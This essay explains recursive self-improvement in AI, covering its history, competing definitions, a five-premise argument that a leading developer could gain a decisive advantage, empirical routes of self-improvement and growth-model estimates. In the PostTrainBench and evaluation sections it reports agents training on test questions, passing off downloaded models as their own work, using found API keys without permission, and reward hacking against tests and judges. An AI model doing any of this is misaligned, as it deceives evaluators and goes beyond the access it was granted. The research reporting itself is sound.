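# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the argument for a short, dangerous window before takeoff

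## What recursive self-improvement is, and the argument for a dangerous window

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute even more. The term covers both today's situation, where human researchers still take part, and a hypothetical one where they no longer do. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and it became a practical matter once AI companies began handing their own programming and experiments to AI models. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

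Some writers go further and argue that this loop could compress years of AI progress into months, and that the first developer to enter it could gain a decisive advantage before rivals or governments can respond. Whether the loop would have these effects depends a good deal on what AI research consists of.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not much use as an assistant.

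Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. In part of this training, the model imitates good examples. Another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to a correct answer. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this method with many of the recent gains in mathematics and coding. Those gains bear directly on recursive self-improvement because so much of AI research is coding.

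Most of the daily work happens around these two stages. Researchers try out ideas on small models, where a failed experiment uses little compute, and then test the promising ones on larger models. They evaluate each candidate model for ability and safety. When a model passes, the developer runs many copies of it at once, for customers and for its own staff. The term "AI R&D" covers all of this work, which Anthropic divides into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

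AI development uses computing power, or compute, in three ways that matter to the argument about RSI. Training compute produces the model. Experimental compute goes into the trial runs that show which ideas work. Inference compute runs finished models, and so determines how many AI "researchers" a company could put to work. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate this number in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. However, a chip running a copy of a model is unavailable for experiments or training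 at that moment.

Better software lets developers do more with the same chips. This is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700. Developers can also use a software improvement in their research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. For this reason, Chan and colleagues concentrate on a software intelligence explosion, a dramatic speed-up that comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more chips.

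### From Turing to "recursive self-improvement"

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines able to learn would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Turing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, finds the idea in Good's writing by 1959.

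The classic statement of the argument is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition on which later writers have built research programmes. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

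Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. He treats machine design as purely intellectual work, but the AI R&D just described also requires chips, data and months of waiting. And a machine that outperforms any single person does not outperform the thousands of specialists who build a frontier model unless many copies of it can work together about as well as those specialists do.

Good's argument also has a logical gap. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the first successor is 10 percent better than its parent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but their total improvement levels off at about 21 percent. An explosion requires a further assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis" in 2010. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design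 intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of definitions from Good onward). This is an empirical claim and could be false. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms. If ideas become harder to find, or some necessary input runs short, even full automation may not lead to an explosion.

Good also guessed at the size of the gap between human-level and ultraintelligent machines. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one could be built for double the cost. The paper gives no support for this figure. His guess is an early example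 of an assumption that recurs in later literature, that progress passes quickly through human-level ability.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came a generation later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was already writing about "seed AI" in the late 1990s. A mailing-list message headed *Re: seed AI* preserves a definition of the term: an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines seed AI as a system designed for, among other things, "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues regard the phrase's origin as unclear but think it plausible that Yudkowsky coined it. The 2001 text also describes a single winner, which Good's account does not. Yudkowsky's default scenario is a "hard takeoff", in which the first self-modifying AI reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours and then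 has at least the potential for "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

### What people now mean by the term

Yudkowsky pictured a program editing its own code. Today's systems are huge tables of weights produced by an industrial process, and "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) now refers to several different things. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that some leading companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job by itself. Anthropic's essay uses a strict definition, under which RSI is a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, one of the essay's two authors, used a broader definition in a newsletter the same month, which Cunningham also quotes. He called the autonomous successor-builder the "maximalist"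 version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in AI companies' own productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues respond to this confusion by largely dropping the term and defining four separate conditions, which match fairly well the four senses people already use.

| Sense of "RSI" | What has to be true | Where things stand in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI help with AI research | The output of today's AI goes into making tomorrow's | True for years |
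| Full automation | AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost, without them | Not reached |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing hardware | Probably not yet, by the tentative estimate of Cunningham and colleagues |
| Growth to infinity | Capability becomes infinite in finite time | A property of certain equations |

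People often mistake evidence for one of these rows for evidence for the next, which weakens the argument. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. That is true, but it is almost no evidence of acceleration. Even full automation would not guarantee acceleration, because an entirely artificial research staff could still find each advance harder than the last and slow down. Progress could also accelerate without full automation, while a fixed number of humans stayed involved. And even if AI could do the research, regulation or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

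"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth to infinity, while Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The second meaning is more useful, because nothing physical becomes infinite and an enormous but finite speed-up would still matter. David Roodman, whose model of long-run economic growth does reach infinity, has commented that a real explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

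Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, objects instead that the phrase leaves the "self" unclear. No model today directly improves itself. A developer builds a loop in which an automatic signal, such as whether code passes a test, replaces human judgement on one kind of task, and the loop can be no better than that signal. Salvaggio adds that today's agents are many instances of one trained model. Without fresh variety, they may amplify their own output, like a microphone placed in front of its loudspeaker.

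On one reading, the "self" in recursive self-improvement is the developer as a whole, including its staff, models, code and chips, so the term doesn't require a self inside the model. How far models can improve at research is a harder question, because they have improved fastest on work that a program can grade, and much research can't be graded that way. Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, though its essay suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

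### The argument, premise by premise

Neither RSI nor an intelligence explosion is enough to make one developer dominant. Spelled out, the argument for that outcome has five premises.

1. AI systems can do AI R&D, meaning most or all of the engineering and research behind their successors. Chan and colleagues expect much more automation within a few years and take full automation in that time seriously. Doubters point to the judgement that the work requires.
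2. The loop overcomes diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has demanded ever more researchers. The automated workforce has to grow in number and skill faster than the problems get harder.
3. No bottleneck stops the loop early. Experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever its designers are.
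4. The leader pulls away from its rivals. A head start of a few months has to widen as the leader's AI researchers improve. It would shrink if ideas and models spread quickly, or if the followers' own loops ran just as fast.
5. The leader can turn the gap into power before others react. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made "decisive strategic advantage" the standard name for a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Against this premise stand the slowness of physical experiments, supply chains and regulation, and the chance that threatened rivals act first.

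Serious people dispute each of these five premises, and the conclusion needs all of them. Anyone who gives each premise a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 33 percent. The probabilities need to be conditional because the premises are related. For instance, a steeper acceleration would make it easier for a leader to pull away. Multiplying the probabilities as if the premises were independent would make the argument seem weaker than it is.

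Much of the argument can survive even if one of its premises is false. If diminishing returns eventually slow progress, millions of artificial researchers could still produce a burst of it first. If several developers go through the loop at the same time, no single one dominates, but all of them may be running systems they do not understand. Chan and colleagues list loss of control over AI, and change too fast for society to absorb, as separate dangers of an intelligence explosion, and neither requires a single winner. Rejecting the fourth or fifth premise is therefore a reason to doubt that one company or state would take over, but not much of a reason to feel safe.

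### Which window?

The window begins when AI does most of the leading developer's AI R&D and ends when rivals catch up or outsiders can respond effectively. It opens around the start of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The public may not see it open, since companies use their newest systems internally first. During the window, the leader has capabilities that nobody else can match or check. Its length depends on how fast others move as well as how fast the leader does. A rival three months behind on the same path could close it quickly, but it will never close if the leader uses the time to make itself unassailable.

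People who write about AI risk also use "window" in two other senses that are easy to confuse with this one. The first is the time researchers have to learn how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, before those systems become too capable to correct. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as wanting the option to slow or pause development so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up, which is a proposal to lengthen that time. The second is the time governments have to prepare. Chan and colleagues use this sense when they warn of a "potentially narrow window for action".

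Both of those are already happening, and more of either is welcome, but a longer period in which one developer has an unmatched advantage is the danger described in the argument. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to have their measures ready beforehand. If they are right, most of the time to prepare will be gone by about when the leader's window opens.

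## The ways AI systems improve AI systems

How much could happen in such a window depends on how long each round of improvement takes, from one AI system to the successor it helps make. Ord (2026), a researcher at Oxford, calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He estimates it at seconds for the software wrapped around a model, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

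| Route | One round takes | What goes in | What comes out | What checks the result | The ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software shell | Seconds to hours | A fixed model and the code around it | A better shell | Automatic tests | The ability of the model inside |
| Post-training and synthetic data | Days to weeks | A pretrained model, examples, practice problems | A more useful model | Benchmarks, answer-checking programs, other models | What the pretrained model can learn, and what anyone can grade |
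| Pretraining methods | Months | Text, code, training algorithms, chips | A new base model | Small trial runs, then the full run | The length and cost of large runs |
| Chip design | A year or more | A specification and earlier designs | A layout ready for the factory | Simulation and verification, then test chips | What the factory can make |
| Chip manufacture | Years to decades | Machines, materials, factories | More or better chips | Measurements on finished chips | Physical experiments and construction |

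### The software shell

An AI agent consists of a language model and a shell of ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model act. The shell runs the model's commands, returns the results, and controls what information the model retains and when it tries again. Because the shell is code, an agent that can program can rewrite its own shell without changing the model's weights.

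The best-known demonstration comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested changes instead. They started with a single simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its test results, proposed one new feature and added it to its own code. Automatic tests then scored the new version, which joined the archive if it could still edit code.

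The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of software problems from real projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The new features were the kind a competent engineer would add, such as viewing a file by line numbers, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best one. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two rounds going at once, so each new agent took roughly eight hours. Testing whether new code helps takes much longer than writing it, which a model can do in seconds.

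Ord thinks a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own shell would soon stop improving. A shell can't supply knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks. It can only reduce waste, for instance by showing the model the relevant part of a file instead of all of it, and there is a limited amount of waste to remove. The results from the Darwin Gödel Machine fit the view that a shell's ceiling depends on the model inside it. When Zhang and colleagues put other models into the best shell, it scored 33 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two had scored a similar 23 and 19 percent in the original shell.

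Still, one result of the experiment does look recursive. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every modification, the gains tapered off quickly, whereas improved agents that modified themselves kept improving. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) argue in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that a comparison like this doesn't isolate the improver's effect, because the agents differed in what they were modifying as well as in who did the modifying. A cleaner design, which they call a swap test, gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, and compares the successors. Of the 26 studies they found that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four had made that comparison.

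In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that comes close to improving itself. The system, AIDE², rewrites the shell of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that staff at the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. The rewritten agent also improved on four benchmarks that were not used to select the rewrites.

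The human-built agent had been proposing the rewrites until this test, when Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the improved agents. They ran both agents three times each from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one, a result they call inconclusive. So the loop produced an agent that was better at research tasks, but there is no good evidence yet that it produced one that was better at improving agents, which it would need to do to accelerate.

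Some results hint that the ability to make improvements can transfer to new tasks. *Hyperagents*, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that these agents, once evolved, produced gains on the unfamiliar task of grading olympiad mathematics, where the initial agent produced none. The underlying model stays the same, however, and Zhang and colleagues identify it as the limit on their system.

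### Post-training and synthetic data

Post-training does change the weights. It also takes much less time than pretraining, and an agent can attempt it on a single chip if the model is small.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can post-train models on their own. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, an AI chip common in data centres. It had to find or write its own training data and build everything else from scratch. The benchmark used four models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, coding, the use of software tools, creative writing and medical advice. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the original pretrained models and 51.1 percent for the versions post-trained by their developers.

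The 23.2 percent score somewhat overstates what the agents achieved. Giving the original models a few worked examples, with no training, raises their score to 18.1 percent, so part of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models the expected format. On narrow targets, though, the agents could beat professionals. One agent, which had to improve performance on only a single test of calling software functions correctly, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent. Google's own version, which had to be a general assistant, scored 67 percent.

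In one logged run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 started training a model on about 203,000 coding examples and ran out of time after several hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file, and trained again on 30,000. The model went from solving none of the coding problems to solving 37.3 percent. The fees for using Claude Opus 4.5 were less than five dollars.

Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Others found API keys, which give access to paid AI services, and used them without permission to generate data. Rank and colleagues had another language model check for the banned kinds of cheating and gave any flagged run the untouched model's score.

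Progress has been quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9 percent on PostTrainBench, and Opus 4.5 reached 17.1 percent two months later. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 percent on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, only 8.3 points below the developer's own version. A single model can be an easier or harder target than all four together, so the overall gap may not have closed by as much.

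Researchers are now also training models to do post-training. Most follow-up systems give the agent a better workflow, for example by organising its search for data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead describes a large supply of post-training practice tasks from which a model can learn the skill itself. If that works, the improvement is stored in the model's weights, and the next agent starts with it.

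### Pretraining methods

A better pretraining method lets developers get the same model sooner or get a better model from the same run. AI has shown clearer results on the first, which is much easier to check.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, is the standard example. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models propose changes to the code. The evaluator runs each new version, and the best correct ones go into a database that supplies the models' next starting points. Selection also preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

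One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that carries out a heavily used calculation on a chip. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel in its Gemini models by 23 percent. This shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, which is less than a day on a three-month run. The effect on training was much smaller than the speedup because the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

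Pretraining has always improved largely through small gains. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year over the long run and attributes most of this to many incremental changes. Around 110 separate savings of 1 percent would compound to a threefold improvement. A person or AI system can therefore make a meaningful contribution without a brilliant discovery, provided they can find enough small improvements.

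AlphaEvolve has since spread to other work. Google DeepMind (2026) says that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These examples still involve doing a given calculation faster. Testing whether a new method makes a model more capable requires training a model with it. Small trial runs give early results, but these may not hold at full size, and a full run takes months.

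### Designing and making chips

The hardware routes require AI to improve physical objects. Designing a new chip normally costs over $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), by the chip start-up Verkor. Verkor's system of AI agents took 80 hours to design and test an accelerator for one part of running a language model. The accelerator ran on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers use for prototypes.

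The two figures are not directly comparable, because the conventional one covers a complete commercial chip, including physical layout and packaging, and an FPGA prototype skips much of that. Peddie points out in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that Redwood Nano, an accelerator that an AI system generated in under two weeks for the company Architect Labs, is also an FPGA prototype. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that got further, in which one person, directing AI agents in evenings and weekends, took a design from nothing to tape-out in five weeks. Tape-out is when a finished design goes to the factory, and this one went on a shared production run for small community projects.

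Large companies use AI for parts of chip design. AlphaEvolve proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, the TPUs, and Google DeepMind added it to an upcoming chip after checks confirmed that the circuit still computed correctly. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has described this kind of work as TPUs helping to design the next generation of TPUs.

Faster design would shorten the wait for a new chip, but a factory still has to make it. Manufacturing is the slowest route and has produced the least so far. AI can propose a new material or process step in minutes, but somebody then has to try it on real equipment. Genewein and colleagues expect this to dampen self-improvement, because more computation can't speed up chemical reactions or replace the experiment. A better process may also need new machines and a new factory.

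### Better data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues compare the ways AI systems improve themselves with the ways humans became more capable. They liken rewriting code and chip designs to genetic evolution, and add two other routes that correspond to culture and cooperation.

In the cultural route, AI systems improve later systems through the data they produce. Later systems can reuse earlier systems' proofs, software tools, simulators, notes and worked solutions instead of working them out again, and can also train on them. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by training on its own output, with no change to its design. Its search found better moves than its neural network would have picked alone, the network learned to imitate those moves, and the improved network made the next search better. Similarly, a language model can use a lot of compute to solve a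 hard problem, and its successors can train on the solution.

A system that trains on data it generates needs a source of improvement somewhere in the loop. AlphaZero used search to find better moves and the rules of the game to determine who had won. A language model that trains on its own unfiltered output tends to stop improving or get worse, which Salvaggio compares to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. Genewein and colleagues think extra computation when the model answers may be enough to raise the quality of generated data, at least in some fields. It is unclear how far that extends beyond mathematics and code.

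In the cooperative route, a group of agents improves by specialising. If each agent does what it is best at, the group gets more done with the same compute. It can use the freed compute to run more agents, which allows finer specialisation, and the cycle repeats. Human economies grew this way. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

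For AI this is mostly a hypothesis. Today's specialists are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and the benefit comes from working in parallel. Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination, and agents share shortcuts as readily as discoveries. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where an agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others.

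### Why checkable work improves first

Apart from the physical routes, these results depend a lot on automatic grading. AlphaEvolve's kernels, the shells in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the narrow wins on PostTrainBench all come from tasks where a program can score an attempt without human help.

A quick score helps with both search and training. Most ideas fail (AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99), so the pace of a search depends on how many a system can try. An agent can try hundreds of bad ideas when each trial takes a minute, but when each takes three months, it needs to find a good one within the first few tries. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) makes this case for kernels, whose correctness and speed can be measured automatically. In training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives models much of their practice on work that can be scored quickly. Ord suggests that where no such rewards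 exist, performance may plateau even with unlimited compute.

Some safety research benefits too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve started from a simple design and closed about half the gap in test error between that design and the best possible performance. The researchers recommend such methods for safety problems that people can express as a number to optimise. Wen and colleagues' automated researcher, from April 2026, works on another such problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model oversees the training of a stronger one. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have beaten human experts on a safety research problem without human help.

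Whole research projects are harder to score. The AI Scientist, a system by Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, generates ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Chan and colleagues cite an automated pipeline of this type whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. That is a milestone, but workshops have lower standards for acceptance than the conferences that host them, and reviewers judge a paper on what it reports, not on whether anyone will build on it. Srikanth and colleagues review studies that show a similar limit in ratings of ideas. Experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than those of human researchers, but the advantage shrank once people had carried out the ideas.

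A score can also mislead. Srikanth and colleagues had agents write kernels that ran fast in isolation, then measured how much of the speed-up remained in real training programs. They classed 55 percent of the starting agent's cases as reward hacking, meaning a better score without the benefit it was supposed to measure. The rate fell to 32 percent for the final agent, although nobody had selected for honesty. Chen and colleagues describe worse cases, including one in which a model trained against its own judge, and the judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same.

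Genewein and colleagues call this general difficulty the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. The better a system gets at optimising, the more thoroughly it exploits any flaw in the test, and once systems pass human level, nobody may be able to write a better test. They may be right, but AI research has more usable tests than most fields. A developer can at least train a model and measure what it can do, often much faster than a biologist can find out whether a new drug works.

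### Why software would set the pace

The argument for a short window relies mostly on the software routes: shells, post-training, pretraining and data. A company can replace every running copy of a model with a better one on the chips it already has, but a better chip design doesn't improve those chips.

Some software improvements take much longer than others, however. If the window lasts six months, an agent working at the speed of the Darwin Gödel Machine could revise its shell more than 500 times, though most of those revisions would achieve little if Ord is right. In the same period, a developer could complete about two consecutive three-month pretraining runs, and a new chip might not get past the design stage.

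Much therefore depends on post-training, which developers can repeat on the same base model between pretraining runs. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around long training runs. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which include synthetic practice tasks, have begun to match or exceed pretraining in compute. If those stages can keep adding ability to an existing model, the self-improvement loop could repeat every few weeks. If they mainly bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining, progress will stall for much the same reason as it does with the shell, and the developer will have to wait for the next big pretraining run.

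## When the feedback loop speeds up instead of fading

A loop that repeats every few weeks would produce many improvements, but progress accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. That depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) uses a toy example to show how the feedback loop can either speed up or fade. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress fades in this case because the work needed for each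 doubling triples while the workforce only doubles.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, so in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

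### The Jones model

Most of the literature expresses the same idea with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. As Ord writes it:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which in work on AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

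The exponent λ describes how much research speeds up when more researchers work on it. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work and all have to coordinate.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A, which is dA/dt divided by A, equals δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows whenever β is above zero. With a β of 0.4, for example, each doubling of A takes about 32 percent longer than the one before. Jones argued that modern economies grew steadily because the population, and with it the number of researchers, kept rising.

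Together the exponents determine how fast the research workforce has to grow to keep progress steady. Efficiency (A) grows at a constant rate when it grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce (L). This ratio, r, is called the returns to research effort, and it is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, for example, a workforce that doubles every two years doubles efficiency every year.

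Now let AI do all the research. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers once each of them needs half the compute, so L = compute × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r > 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates without new chips or human staff. If r is below 1, every gain lowers the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals.

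Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which is called p here. Both r and p equal 1 at the threshold but differ everywhere else, so values of r from other papers can't be compared directly with Ord's.

The step L = compute × A is exact if A measures how efficiently a finished model runs. Existing estimates of r for AI research, however, measure how efficiently developers can train a model, and more efficient training mostly gives them a more capable model instead of more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Ord adds that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their intelligence does not. He treats this model as something of a lower bound, since a developer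 could also use the research to make its AI more intelligent.

### A worked example

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 percent less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2, the third 4.5 and the fourth 4.0. The infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.871), or about 46 months, though nobody expects a real system to follow the equation that far.

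With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| p | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Time to a 32-fold gain | 23 months | 30 months | 35 months |
| Time to a 1,000-fold gain | 35 months | 5 years | 7 years |
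| Time to a million-fold gain | 43 months | 10 years | 21 years |

The three cases differ little after one year. Efficiency has risen about 4.5-fold in the first, fourfold in the second and 3.8-fold in the third. Published estimates of annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold, so nobody could use a year of such data to tell the cases apart. An AI company could be well into an acceleration before its efficiency figures showed it.

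Progress can be fast even when the feedback loop fades. In the third case, efficiency still improves a thousandfold in seven years. Forethought gives an example with a faster start, in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which Forethought thinks is roughly how fast the best systems improve today with new hardware included. The systems at the start of that year could already do all of AI research. If r were 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

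### What the estimates of r rest on

To estimate r, researchers usually divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) gives a low estimate of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, which means that doubling research effort raised productivity by only about a quarter. If AI software had the same r and λ were 1, the feedback loop would fade almost immediately, because each doubling after full automation would take more than four times as long as the last.

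Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used the same data. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, which gives an estimate of 0.27 for r. A more careful statistical fit gave about 0.25. But the two series rise together so closely that, for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data carry only about as much information as three. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also could not show with statistical confidence that research input affected productivity. The estimate of r is still usable for anyone who accepts on other grounds that it did, but the data alone give it little support.

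Software has done better than the wider economy. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed several kinds of program in the same way, and Forethought lists the results. For chess, they used the playing strength of Stockfish, a free program improved by volunteers, to work out how much less computing time each version needed to play equally well.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Source |
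|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Erdil and colleagues, with Bloom's data |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1.1 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |

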